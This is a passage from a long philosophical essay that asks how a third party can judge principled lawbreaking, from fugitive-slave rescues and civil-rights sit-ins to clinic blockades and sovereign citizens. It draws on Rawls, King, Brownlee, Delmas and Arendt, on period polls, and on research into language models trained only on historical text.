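| Fugitive-slave rescues | Mostly secret; some public rescues | Usually none; some armed rescues and a killing at Christiana | Mostly evaded; many Oberlin rescuers chose jail over bail | None for the enslaved; white men could vote, most Black Northerners could not | Slaveholders, who lost people they claimed as property; some pursuers; rescuers and recaptured fugitives |
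| Sit-ins and Birmingham | Open | None by trained protesters; some by onlookers; much by police and opponents | Accepted, while appealing convictions | Widely denied to Black Southerners | Mainly the protesters; merchants lost trade |
| Massive resistance in Virginia | Open, mostly by statute | Little by officials; mobs and bombings elsewhere in the South | Planners tried to avoid any; officials obeyed most final rulings | Full, with control of the legislature; the state kept many Black citizens from voting | Black children above all; also white pupils shut out of closed schools |
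| Operation Rescue | Open, though many withheld their names | Pledged nonviolence but obstructed people physically; others attacked clinics and killed | Many accepted jail; the organisation resisted some fines | Full for the blockaders, who said they acted for the unborn | Patients and staff; whether the blockades prevented a greater harm is the disputed question |
| Sovereign citizens | Often openly defiant; some use false documents | Usually none; some have killed police officers | Rejected, along with the court's authority | Generally full, though some renounce it | Opponents in court, creditors and officials; followers who lose money, homes or liberty |

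## What history's verdict is and when it becomes available

King told Kilpatrick that the right point of view would ultimately win, and people make a similar prediction when they say that a cause is on the right side of history. The phrase can mean that the cause won, that most people now approve of it, or that it was in fact right. Someone deciding whether to help a lawbreaker needs to know whether the lawbreaker's cause is right. Victory and approval can only be evidence of that, and they often come after the decision has to be made.

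### Winning, approval and being right

Segregationists eventually lost, but anyone judging in 1910 would have had to say they had won. Black men in the South gained the vote after the Civil War, but white Southerners then took it away, partly by violence, and in 1896 the Supreme Court approved segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson*. A cause can also gain approval after it has lost. The Cherokee who resisted expulsion from Georgia in the 1830s lost their land, yet few people now defend the expulsion.

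James Whitman, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Verdict of Battle and the “Right Side” of History*, calls it "nonsense" to treat victory in war as a judgement on the cause. He points out that some of the Allies took the outcome of the Second World War as proof that Western liberalism was destined to triumph, while others took it as equally clear proof that communism was.

Approval does not make a cause right either. In the early twentieth century many educated people supported eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law for sterilising people whom the state judged unfit. If approval made a cause right, compulsory sterilisation would have been right in 1927 and become wrong later. The Week's *The most bullying argument in politics* mentions eugenics alongside absolute monarchy, whose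 defenders once expected history to vindicate them, to argue that history's verdict is never really final.

Critics of appeals to "the right side of history" usually object that history has no direction of its own. *Making Sense of the Right Side of History* (2022) constructs a version of the appeal that doesn't assume such a direction, and concludes that it fails too.

### What Americans thought in the 1960s

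The civil-rights protests have about as good a reputation today as any lawbreaking in American history. Polls from the time, archived at the Roper Center, show that public opinion was less favourable then.

| Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 1961 | The 67% of adults who gave an answer when asked who the Freedom Riders were | Do you approve of the Freedom Riders' actions? | 22% approve, 61% disapprove |
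| May–June 1961 | All adults | Will sit-ins, "freedom buses" and other demonstrations help or hurt the chances of integration in the South? | 28% help, 57% hurt |
| June 1963 | All adults | Are mass demonstrations more likely to help or hurt the cause of racial equality? | 27% help, 60% hurt |
| August 1963 | The 71% of adults who had heard of the planned March on Washington | What are your feelings about it? | 23% favourable, 60% unfavourable |
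| May 1964 | All adults | Same question as in June 1963 | 16% help, 74% hurt |
| May 1965 | All adults | Which side have you tended to take over Selma? | 48% civil-rights groups, 21% State of Alabama |
| December 1966 | White adults | Is King helping or hurting the cause of civil rights? | 36% helping, 50% hurting |

King himself was also unpopular. In 1966, the last time Gallup measured his rating in his lifetime, 32% of Americans viewed him positively and 63% negatively, according to People's Pundit Daily (2020).

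Most of these questions asked whether protest worked, so the figures don't show that most Americans favoured segregation. A person could want integration and still think that sit-ins would set it back. The Freedom Riders question comes closer to a moral judgement. So does a Harris poll question from August 1966, which asked white Americans whether they would think it justified to march and protest if they were in Black Americans' position. 54% said no.

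Black Americans saw things differently. In February 1965, 94% of Black adults in a Harris survey rated King's work for civil rights positively. A 1969 survey found that 74% thought the leaders' marches, picketing and demonstrations were helping, and 10% thought they were hurting. Because most Americans were white, the national figures mostly reflected white people's opinions of protests on behalf of others. A third party who followed majority opinion in 1961 would have turned the Freedom Riders away, but might well have helped them after listening to the people living under segregation.

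The public sometimes judged protests quickly. State troopers beat marchers at Selma on 7 March 1965, and by May more than twice as many Americans sided with the civil-rights groups as with Alabama. The pollster Andrew Kohut called the public's verdict on Selma clear, even though opinions about civil rights in general were very mixed. But this approval did not extend to protest in general. In July 1965, more people still thought demonstrations had hurt the cause (45%) than helped it (36%).

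### How the abolitionists' reputation changed

Time alone does not secure a verdict, since the one on the abolitionists was still not secure in 1940, seventy-five years after slavery ended. In *Writing and Rewriting the Antislavery Struggle*, the historian Claire Parfait writes that Northerners praised the abolitionists just after the war, but that a different story took hold from the late 1870s, as white Americans in the North and South made peace with each other. In that story, slavery had been a mild institution that would have died out by itself, and fanatics had helped to cause a needless war.

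Theodore Roosevelt wrote in 1887 that the abolitionists had received "absurdly exaggerated praise". He granted that they were brave and sincere, but thought that they had done little to end slavery and that much of what they did had harmed their own cause. In 1961, most Americans similarly told Gallup that the sit-ins would hurt the protesters' cause. Ulrich B. Phillips's *American Negro Slavery* (1918), which shaped the field for decades, described the plantation as a kind of school where kindness was the rule. In 1940 Frank Owsley, the president of the Southern Historical Association, said that neither Goebbels nor Stalin's propagandists had matched the vulgarity of the abolitionists' attacks on the South. Other white historians of the 1940s and 1950s treated the abolitionists as fanatics or neurotics.

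Some writers objected to the prevailing account at the time. W. E. B. Du Bois called it propaganda in *Black Reconstruction* (1935) and argued that abolitionists had attacked slavery because it was wrong. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. wrote in *Partisan Review* (1949) that historians who blamed the war on extremists claimed to keep moral judgement out of history, yet judged the abolitionists and radicals all the time. He also argued that the South would not have reformed itself if the abolitionists had kept quiet, because it had removed any hope of reform from within by suppressing free discussion of slavery.

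Historians reversed their verdict on the abolitionists in the late 1950s and 1960s. Martin Duberman, who edited an influential collection of essays on the abolitionists in 1965, said openly that many historians viewed them favourably because of their own commitment to the civil-rights movement. The old and new verdicts rested on different evidence, though a sceptic might distrust both because each looks like a product of its period. Phillips had deliberately set aside the testimony of "aged survivors", along with polemics and pamphlets, as unreliable. Du Bois told his readers to consult the narratives that former slaves had written. Anyone in 1935 could have compared the two accounts by checking which one included what the enslaved people themselves reported.

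Black historians had generally never accepted the hostile account of the abolitionists. From the 1870s to the 1940s, writers such as William Wells Brown, George Washington Williams and John Hope Franklin presented the antislavery movement as a just struggle. The view that was taken as history's verdict in 1940 was that of the white historians who ran the profession. The abolitionists took a century to recover the reputation they had briefly held in 1870.

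### Abortion, where there is no verdict

On abortion, it is not even settled which side has won. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973) the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. It overruled that decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) and returned the question to legislatures. Some states then banned nearly all abortions, while voters in others wrote a right to abortion into their state constitutions.

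Opinion has moved much less than the law. In recent surveys, roughly six in ten Americans have said that abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and somewhat fewer than four in ten that it should be illegal in all or most. The polls of 1961 show why such a majority should not be treated as a moral finding. The people who blockaded clinics in 1988 obstructed what was then a constitutional right. Today, someone who helps a patient end a pregnancy in a state that bans abortion may be breaking the law out of the opposite conviction. Both can sincerely expect later generations to take their side, and a third party cannot know now which side those generations will take.

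### Whether agreement is evidence of moral truth

Some philosophers think moral agreement deserves more trust than these reversals suggest. Michael Huemer (2016) gives the strongest version of the argument in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. His argument concerns a trend across many societies and centuries, so one bad decade or one biased generation of historians does not refute it.

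Huemer defends moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks of them. He argues that values around the world have been moving towards liberalism, by which he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing needless violence and coercion. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal in every country. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Torture, conquest and the exclusion of women from voting have also lost support.

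Huemer thinks this pattern needs an explanation because the changes fit one coherent outlook, have continued in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. Genetic evolution is too slow to explain them. Racism didn't decline in the 1960s because racists started having fewer children, for example. Ascribing the changes to culture leaves open why so many cultures changed in the same way. Huemer thinks people slowly overcame their biases and came to see moral truths, much as different societies came to agree about astronomy. He adds that belief in human equality doesn't look like a product of bias, since both evolution and tradition would lead people to favour their own group.

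Jeroen Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the changes were not independent, so their agreement is less remarkable than it looks. Campaigns against slavery and against racism overlapped, and movements borrowed each other's arguments. Countries also influenced one another through example, negotiation and force. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, for instance, was negotiated at the United Nations after a world war. Many societies became richer and more industrial over the same period, which could have shifted their values in similar ways.

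Hopster's most telling example is slavery, which people had questioned long before abolitionists made much progress. Citing Nigel Pleasants, he argues that abolition succeeded once the market economy and wage labour offered a workable alternative. If recognising the moral truth had been the main cause, one would expect abolition to have followed it sooner.

Hopster concludes that there are no moral truths independent of human minds, but his evidence matters even to people who reject that conclusion. A moral realist can accept that slavery is objectively wrong and still ask what led people to agree that it is. If armies, trade or diplomatic pressure spread a belief, the number of countries that hold it is weak evidence that it is true. Hopster credits the defeat of Nazi Germany with much of the liberal shift after 1945. If Nazi Germany had won, it might have produced its own consensus and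 cited that as evidence for its moral views.

That seems a serious objection to relying on how many people agree, but how they came to agree can still matter. Agreement carries more weight if it survived open argument that included the people the practice affected, a condition the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has emphasised in her work on abolition. The white historians' consensus of 1940 did not meet that condition, because it formed while the profession largely ignored its Black members.

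Even if Huemer is right about the trend, it is of limited help to someone who has to act. A farmer in 1851 could have noticed that Britain and France had already abolished slavery in their colonies, but a Southerner looking for the trend in 1900 would have seen Black citizens losing rights they had won thirty years earlier. Huemer allows that much moral knowledge may still elude us, so later generations may reject some of what we now agree on. The trend also doesn't settle the dispute over abortion, which is not among the issues he lists. One side appeals to the equal dignity of the unborn and the other to that of women, and both could call their cause the next step towards liberalism.

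### Hindsight in a language model's training text

A language model trained on recent text has learned the present verdict on slavery and segregation, because nearly everything people now write about either condemns it. If someone asks it whether a farmer in 1851 should have hidden a fugitive slave, it will probably give an answer that most readers today would accept. That answer doesn't show that the model could have reached the same view from what was known in 1851, because it may only be repeating what later writers concluded.

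Researchers who use language models for forecasting call this problem lookahead bias. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes how a model can seem to predict an event that it has memorised, and recommends training a model only on text from before a chosen date. The same remedy could in principle separate moral judgement from moral hindsight.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *ProgressGym* to study moral change with language models built from historical text. They worried that AI systems trained on present-day preferences would entrench present-day moral mistakes, and wanted training methods that could learn how human values change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and built 18 models from it, a small one and a large one for each of nine centuries. They then asked each model 5,104 questions, mostly about moral dilemmas and worldviews, and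 summarized its answers in 19 numbers.

The researchers then set three challenges for an AI system that meets these models century by century. In PG-Follow, the system must keep its profile close to that of the current century. In PG-Predict, it must match the profiles of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the system's outputs help train the model that stands in for the human population, and the score depends on where that population's values end up.

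The score for PG-Predict shows how they define progress:

U = Σₙ Σₘ max_{k≥m} ⟨φ(ŝₖ), φ(θₙ)⟩

Here φ(θₙ) is the AI system's profile at century n, φ(ŝₖ) is the profile of the historical model for century k, and the angle brackets give their similarity. For each century m, the formula takes the system's best match with that century or any later one, and adds up the results, so a close match with the last century can count nine times but a match with the first can count only once.

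A system therefore earns a high score by resembling later people, whether or not those people were right. ProgressGym reports that its historical texts became much less religious after the sixteenth century. If values drifted in the same direction, a system that anticipated the drift would get credit for progress, although many people would deny that it was progress. ProgressGym is useful for testing whether a system predicts what later generations will approve of, but it can't test whether the system recognises what is right when later generations go wrong.

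The models also retain hindsight, because Qiu and colleagues started from Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on modern text, and trained it further on the text of each century. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Ted Underwood and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training can remove a model's modern perspective. They adapted a modern OpenAI model using 250 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, on subjects that people now understand quite differently. The adapted model imitated the period well enough to fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell its answers from real period text. The researchers tentatively concluded that a faithful model may have to be trained on period text from the start.

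### Models that have read only old text

Several teams have since built such models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) announced a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained only on English text from before 1931. To check that no later information had leaked into the training data, they measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to the model. According to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, the surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Its developers tested it and other historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and found the models' knowledge broadly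 consistent with their cutoffs.

These checks concern facts. There is less evidence about moral attitudes, but it suggests that models reproduce the prejudices of their period. Boing Boing's writer compared talkie to an educated gentleman of the imperial era, well read and "full of bad ideas". *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a family of Polish models trained on text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller of two models tested produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger imitated a population study, with made-up numbers. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw led to a birth notice. The first prompt invited a familiar kind of antisemitic article, so the result shows that the models had learned the genre, but not what they would conclude if given arguments on both sides.

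*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) went further into moral questions, using 12 chosen from about 420 candidates, all of which would have made sense in 1930 and still matter now. The researchers sampled talkie's answers repeatedly and selected the position it took most often, together with a reason. Participants could question the model freely before trying to predict its verdicts. The study therefore measures how well people today can understand a past moral outlook, not whether the model could have seen beyond it.

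A direct test would give a dated model the arguments on both sides of a dispute that was open at its cutoff and see which side it favoured. The test should also include causes that reformers of the time supported and later generations rejected, such as eugenics for a model with a 1930 cutoff. A model that favoured whatever sounded modern and scientific might back both racial equality and compulsory sterilisation. Talkie's makers have also released a modern twin with the same architecture and amount of training computation, so researchers could give both models the same cases and estimate how much of the modern model's moral judgement depends on later text.

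The results would still need careful interpretation. Talkie learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), against roughly 15 trillion for Llama 3, so a poor answer might reflect weak reasoning more than the prejudices of 1930. A good answer might only repeat arguments that abolitionists and early civil-rights campaigners had already published. Another language model also graded Talkie's answers during the last stage of training, which could have introduced present-day attitudes.

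Old text has gaps that no cutoff can fix. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* found that the characters talkie tends to produce were mostly the sort of well-off, literate people who got into print, such as physicians, journalists and gentlemen, with a surprising number from London. A model trained on that record would learn far more from people who wrote about slavery than from people who had lived under it. In 1918, Phillips worked from a similarly lopsided selection that he had chosen himself.

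## Sincerity and the manner of disobedience

Someone who cannot wait for later generations to judge a cause can still look at the sincerity and conduct of the people who break the law for it. King suggested both tests in his debate with Kilpatrick, when he offered respect to anyone who acted from conscience and asked them to resist peacefully and lovingly. Some philosophers have since tried to define a sincere conviction, and others have described in more detail how a conscientious person breaks the law.

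### What makes a conviction sincere

The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee (2015), in *Reply to Critics*, defended four conditions for a sincere moral conviction. If a woman believes that eating meat is wrong, for example, the conditions would be:

- consistency: she avoids meat as far as she can;
- universality: she thinks that eating it is wrong for other people too;
- non-evasion: she accepts the costs of living by her belief;
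- dialogic effort: she tries to explain her reasons to people who disagree.

None of these conditions requires the lawbreaker to be right. Brownlee wanted to allow for mistaken convictions, and she would grant a moral right to disobey even to a neo-Nazi who protested with enough restraint.

The conditions help identify opportunists. Brownlee suggests asking how long a person has been committed to a cause, whether she will argue for it, and how much she gains from it. A politician who took up segregation when it began to win votes would do badly on these questions, and so would the gurus who sell sovereign-citizen documents. In *Expert Report*, written for a Canadian court case against two climate activists, Brownlee (2023) proposed also asking whether the disobedience itself benefits the person, apart from any benefit she would get if the cause succeeded. If it doesn't, there is little reason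 to suspect opportunism. But such a benefit is not always a reason to suspect it. An enslaved woman who ran away gained her freedom by breaking the law, and that is no evidence against her sincerity.

A sincere segregationist can meet all four conditions. He can send his own children to a white school, condemn integration everywhere, go to jail for his belief and explain it openly. He can meet even the universality condition, which seems the most likely to exclude him because he would hardly want others to treat him as he treats Black people. The condition only requires him to apply his principle to everyone, and he does so if he believes that all races should live apart. The philosopher R. M. Hare conceded in the 1960s that even a Nazi could pass a stricter version, if he honestly accepted that he too should die if he turned out to be Jewish. Thomas Hill, one of the critics Brownlee was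 replying to, pointed out that a person can also escape a loose version by claiming an unspecified difference between his case and other people's. Brownlee admitted the force of this and answered that a conscientious person should be able to say what the difference is, but segregationists could readily name many supposed differences.

Brownlee also requires a conviction to be intelligible, coherent and supported by at least some evidence, according to Candice Delmas's *False Convictions and True Conscience* (2015). Delmas doubts that anyone can draw a firm line between convictions that meet this standard and those that don't. Brownlee excludes parents who try to heal a sick child by prayer alone but seems to include people who refuse vaccines, and Delmas sees no clear difference in how the two groups treat evidence. The standard therefore may not reliably exclude segregationists, even though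 their claims about race were false. A stricter standard would exclude more people with false beliefs, but whoever applied it would be judging the beliefs themselves.

The conditions also work poorly for sincere people who hide what they believe or do. Hill imagined a version of Thomas More, the English statesman whom Henry VIII executed, who kept his opposition to the king secret and lived. Brownlee replied that such a man would be less committed to his belief than to his family. That seems too harsh on William Still, who worked in secret because other people's freedom depended on it. Delmas gives the example of Soviet dissidents, who risked the labour camps if they spoke or acted on their beliefs. Brownlee does allow people to keep silent when speaking would be too great a burden, but Delmas objects that observers must then guess how sincere they are, which the condition was supposed to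 make unnecessary.

### What a chatbot can check

Brownlee accepts that people cannot read each other's minds. If an insincere protester behaves exactly like a sincere one, she says, we have to treat them alike. She thinks this will rarely happen, because a lack of conviction usually shows in what people do.

Brownlee's evidence is mostly conduct over months or years, but a chatbot often has only a few paragraphs that the user typed. Anyone can write that they have prayed about a decision and are ready to go to jail. If people learned that writing this brought help, users with no moral convictions would write it too, and it would soon be useless as evidence. A system that can search the web might confirm that a well-known activist has gone to jail several times for the same cause, but it would probably find nothing about a student at her first protest or someone with good reason to work in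 secret.

### Arendt's objection to conscience

In an essay first published in 1970 and collected in *Crises of the Republic*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that lawyers and philosophers were wrong to base civil disobedience on conscience, because conscience is concerned with the self. It warns a person against doing what he could not live with afterwards, but another person may live with it easily. She concluded that "conscience will stand against conscience", and quoted Burke Marshall's comparison of King with Governor Barnett. Common Dreams' *Change the World, Not Yourself, or How Arendt Called Out Thoreau* (2018) adds a more recent pair: people protesting against the treatment of refugees, and Kim Davis, the Kentucky clerk who refused marriage licences to same-sex couples in 2015.

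Arendt also held that the rules of conscience tell people only what not to do. On this view, conscience could lead a Northerner in 1851 to refuse a marshal's order to help catch a slave, but it would not tell him to hide the slave in his barn.

Arendt describes people who engage in civil disobedience as an organised minority held together by a shared opinion. They may each have started from conscience, but once they make their views public, those views become opinions like any others, and the strength of an opinion depends on how many people hold it. She meant this to explain what civil disobedience is and why governments should take it seriously, so it may be unfair to treat it as a test for telling good causes from bad ones. It would be a poor test, because segregationists had whole legislatures on their side, while someone who hid a fugitive might have had only his family.

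Arendt's account depends little on the cause, as her own examples show. She compared disobedient minorities to the "concurrent majorities" of John C. Calhoun, the senator who defended slavery, though she regretted that proslavery arguments had tainted the term. She thought disobedience could aim to restore an earlier state of affairs as well as to change things, and she mentioned the growth of federal power at the expense of states' rights as something it might resist. Kilpatrick could have agreed with much of this. Arendt added that such minorities matter for the quality of their opinions as well as their numbers, but someone then has to judge that quality.

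Her emphasis on shared opinion still has some value, because a group that has argued its case in public has probably met objections that a solitary person never hears. This matters less when the group's members listen only to one another, as many sovereign citizens do.

### Rawls's and King's conditions

Rawls also thought that sincerity was not enough, since no legal order could permit human sacrifice just because the believers were conscientious. He wanted disobedience to be public and nonviolent, and protesters to be willing to accept the legal consequences. A protester who meets these conditions shows what he called fidelity to law. She breaks a particular law but shows that she accepts the legal system as a whole. To act openly and without violence, Rawls said, is to "give bond of one's sincerity", much as a defendant posts bail to show that he will return for trial. He thought this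 was needed because it is hard to convince others that one's acts are conscientious, and hard even to be sure of it oneself.

These conditions describe civil disobedience. For it to be justified, Rawls added, protesters should normally have tried legal appeals in good faith and failed. He also thought they should limit it to clear and serious injustices, and be ready to hold back if so many groups are disobeying at once that they might damage a just constitution.

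In the Birmingham letter, King said that lawbreakers must act openly, lovingly and with a willingness to accept the penalty. An early version explained "lovingly" by contrast with the white mothers in New Orleans who were shown on television screaming racial abuse. The later version keeps only the contrast with the "rabid segregationist". Both comparisons help King because he chose opponents who behaved badly. The segregationist imagined earlier, whose sit-in outside a school fits Rawls's definition, would also meet King's conditions if he were courteous.

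The table applies the main conditions to some of the acts described earlier, and to this imaginary segregationist.

| Act | Public | Nonviolent | Accepts the penalty | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground Railroad | No | Usually | No | Yes, for a fugitive facing capture |
| Oberlin rescue | Yes | Doubtful: some of the crowd had guns | Many did | Yes, with a train about to take Price south |
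| Lunch-counter sit-ins | Yes | Yes | Yes, while appealing | Yes, after years of lawsuits and petitions |
| Prince Edward's night-time grants | No | Yes | No sign of it: they acted before a court could stop them | Arguably, since the county had lost in court |
| Clinic sit-in by people who give their names | Yes | Yes, though it may obstruct patients | Yes | Yes, if legal appeals have failed |
| Courteous segregationist's sit-in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if legal appeals have failed |
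| Sovereign citizen's refusal to pay tax | Sometimes | Usually | No | No: the courts' authority is what he denies |

The conditions exclude some bad conduct, such as the secret payments in Prince Edward County. But they also wrongly exclude the Underground Railroad, which fails two of them even though hiding fugitive slaves is one of the clearest cases of justified lawbreaking. A peaceful clinic sit-in can meet all of the conditions.

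The requirement that lawbreakers act openly causes most of the problems. Rawls called secret breaches of a fugitive slave law "conscientious evasion", which put them outside civil disobedience and outside most of his discussion. King also required openness, but he wrote that if he had lived in Hitler's Germany he would have helped Jews although it was illegal. Anyone who had done so openly would have led the police to them.

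Nonviolence is an imprecise standard. Brownlee notes that a strike by ambulance workers can do more harm than minor damage to property does. Rawls thought that interfering with other people's civil liberties also tends to obscure the civil character of an act. A blockader who lies down in front of a clinic door hits nobody but stops patients from getting in. The lunch-counter students also took up seats that paying customers could have used. An observer has to know which liberties people are entitled to before deciding whether either group interfered with one.

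Accepting the penalty proves less than it seems to. Arendt found it unfortunate that many people treat self-sacrifice as the best proof of seriousness, since single-minded fanaticism is usually "the hallmark of the crackpot". She also quoted a critic's objection that accepting the penalty doesn't justify the act, since nobody thinks willingness to go to prison would justify murder. Penalties are also unequal, as when Charles Langston went to jail for the Oberlin rescue but the man he rescued would otherwise have gone back to slavery. And if a person must accept the penalty to be in the right, the state can make being in the right harder by raising the penalty. Rawls recognised part of this problem when he said that protesters needn't break a harsh treason law to oppose it, because the punishment might be more than anyone should be ready to accept.

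The last-resort condition fails for a different reason. Rawls thought it enough for past appeals to have shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic". He did not require people to exhaust every legal means, since they can always make another speech. But a majority may reject an appeal because it is indifferent to an injustice or because the appeal asks for something unjust. By 1960, segregationists had lost repeatedly in the Supreme Court and could say that they had tried the courts.

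Brownlee refines the condition by asking whether legal action is relatively futile, meaning that it might work eventually but too slowly to prevent the harm. Her example is a person throwing buckets of water on a house fire one at a time, who may put it out eventually, but only after the house is gone. Brownlee applies this to the *Dobbs* decision and argues that telling women they can always vote ignores those who would have to carry unwanted pregnancies before the next election. Opponents of abortion could have made a similar argument in 1988 about abortions that would take place before the law changed. Applying the condition therefore depends on a judgment about the cause, which Brownlee acknowledges by asking whether the cause is just before she considers futility.

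Rawls came close to the symmetry argument. He wrote that if one minority is justified in civil disobedience, so is any other minority in relevantly similar circumstances. He advised groups to presume that their claims are equal, because every injured minority is tempted to think its own claim as strong as any other. But he measured similarity partly by the degree of injustice each group had suffered. A segregationist and a civil-rights activist would disagree about that degree, and the manner of their protests could not settle the disagreement.

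King also did not think that good manners could redeem a bad cause. Towards the end of the letter, he condemned Bull Connor's police in Birmingham and Laurie Pritchett, the police chief of Albany, Georgia, for using "moral means to preserve immoral ends". Both had sometimes treated demonstrators nonviolently in public. For King, then, openness, love and acceptance of the penalty were further duties for someone who had already found a law unjust.

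### The case for uncivil disobedience

Delmas gives the fullest reply to the demand for civility in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), where she argues that principled lawbreaking can be justified even when it is covert, evasive, violent or deliberately offensive, and even in a broadly legitimate democracy. She starts from reasons that philosophers usually give for obeying the law, such as a duty to support just institutions, fairness to fellow citizens and a duty to rescue people in serious danger. She then argues that the same reasons can require people to resist unjust laws or institutions. If someone at the door will lose her freedom unless a stranger hides her, the duty to rescue favours hiding her, and warning the marshal first would make no sense.

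Delmas does not approve of every uncivil act. She asks people who resist to respect others' interests, including life and bodily safety. In her earlier review of Brownlee, she similarly argued that a sincere belief deserves no protection if acting on it harms or endangers people who have not agreed to the risk.

This gives the right answer about the Underground Railroad, but the test is no longer independent of the cause. A witness who sees a man carrying a stranger across a river at night can't tell from the secrecy whether the man is a rescuer or a kidnapper. The witness has to judge whether the law threatens the stranger with a serious wrong, which is a question about the merits of the cause.

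A more neutral rule might permit secrecy when openness would expose an endangered person to capture or death. This would cover fugitive slaves, Jews hiding from the Nazis, and someone who secretly takes a patient across a state line for an abortion that could save her life. An opponent of abortion might claim that the same rule lets him secretly disable a clinic's equipment, because he believes that unborn children are endangered people too. Others would answer that the rule doesn't cover the unborn. The rule can't be used to settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whom it protects.

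Rawls might reply that his theory doesn't cover this problem. He wrote it for a nearly just society, and said that militant resistance to a corrupt system may be justified on other grounds. The United States of 1851, with more than three million people in slavery, was not nearly just. A third party who accepts this can excuse the abolitionists from the requirement of civility. But she has then judged the society to decide which test to use, and a sovereign citizen or a segregationist would also tell her that the system is corrupt.

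### Whether suffering favours the truth

A more ambitious argument links the manner of protest to the justice of the cause. Observers can't see directly who is right, but nonviolent protest works by persuading them, and it may be easier to persuade people that a cause is just when it is. If so, protesters who suffer openly instead of using force would be putting their cause to a test that bad causes tend to fail.

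King often wrote as if this were true. He compared injustice to a boil that heals only when it is opened to the air, and he expected the protests to expose segregation to human conscience and national opinion. In a passage Brownlee quotes, he imagined telling an abuser to punish him "so that the world will know I am right and you are wrong."

When police arrested a student for ordering coffee, or turned a dog on a child for marching, observers learned how segregation worked as well as how much the protesters disliked it. Some changed their minds because of what they saw the police do. These protests had an advantage over ones that show only the protester's endurance. Protesters for many causes cannot show their grievance so directly. Someone who refuses to pay tax because of a distant war shows observers her own hardship, but they have to learn about the war some other way.

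Ten-Herng Lai offers a different account of how punishment helps in *Civil Disobedience, Costly Signals, and Leveraging Injustice*. He argues that civil disobedience works mainly as a costly signal, a message that people believe because faking it would require a sacrifice. Few people who call a law intolerable will spend a month in jail to say so. The sacrifice makes the message reliable and therefore effective, and it comes mostly from state punishment. Lai draws the awkward conclusion that when a state does the decent thing and stops punishing justified protesters, it also weakens their signal.

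A protester will accept jail if speaking out matters more to her than avoiding punishment, so her going to jail shows observers that she cares a great deal. It is little evidence that she is right, unless people with just causes generally care more than people with unjust ones. Delmas gives a reason to doubt that they do, observing that a conviction feels like the voice of conscience to the person who holds it, whether it is true or false.

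There are historical counterexamples in both directions. In Albany, Georgia, in 1961 and 1962, police chief Laurie Pritchett's officers arrested hundreds of civil-rights marchers without beating them in front of the cameras, and sent many to jails in neighbouring counties. The city was still segregated when King left. The marchers' cause was just and they had suffered for it, but Pritchett had avoided the kind of public violence that later shocked the country in Birmingham.

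In Victorian England, the law required parents to have their children vaccinated against smallpox, and many openly refused. Some went to prison rather than pay the fines, and in 1885 a huge crowd marched against the law in Leicester. In 1898 Parliament allowed parents to claim an exemption on grounds of conscience. One can defend the exemption as a matter of liberty, but many campaigners had also claimed that vaccination did not protect against smallpox, which was false regardless of what they sacrificed for it.

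King himself relied on pressure as well as persuasion. He supported the boycott in Birmingham and wrote that direct action should create a crisis in which a community "is forced to confront the issue." Alexander Livingston's *Power for the Powerless* argues that between 1965 and 1968 King developed a theory of mass disobedience based more openly on power, and that the fame of the Birmingham letter has obscured it. Such pressure can be just, but it depends on numbers, organisation and the ability to inflict losses, all of which people with bad causes can also have.

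### What observers see in a protest

Tests of manner also assume that people who disagree about a cause can agree on what its supporters did. The psychologists Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril cast doubt on this in 1954 with a study of a rough football game between Dartmouth and Princeton. They showed students at both universities the same film and asked them to count the fouls. Princeton students saw the Dartmouth team commit an average of 9.8 fouls, more than twice the 4.3 that Dartmouth students saw.

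Dan Kahan and colleagues applied the idea to political protest in *They Saw a Protest* (2012). They showed 202 American adults the same video of a demonstration that police had broken up, and asked them to imagine being jurors in the demonstrators' lawsuit against the police. Half the participants believed the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed the demonstrators were outside a military recruitment centre on a university campus, protesting against the rule that then barred openly gay people from serving.

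The researchers also measured participants' cultural outlooks with questions about equality, authority and how far society should interfere with individuals. They then asked what had happened, including whether the demonstrators had obstructed or threatened pedestrians. People with opposing outlooks who had heard the same story about the protest disagreed sharply. People who shared an outlook also disagreed if they had heard different stories. Participants with egalitarian and individualist views were more likely to see obstruction when they thought the protest was against abortion. Those with hierarchical and communitarian views were more likely to see it when they thought the protest was about gay people in the military.

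Splitting 202 people by both story and outlook leaves small groups, so the study is better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is. Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts later found a similar problem in *Effective for Whom?* (2022). In their experiments in the United States and Israel, people perceived nonviolent resistance by ethnic minorities as more violent than identical resistance by majorities. In a second study, based on the American racial-justice protests of June 2020, people saw white protesters as less violent than Black protesters with the same goals. If observers in 1960 had the same bias, a test of peaceful manner would have put Black students at a disadvantage against the courteous segregationist.

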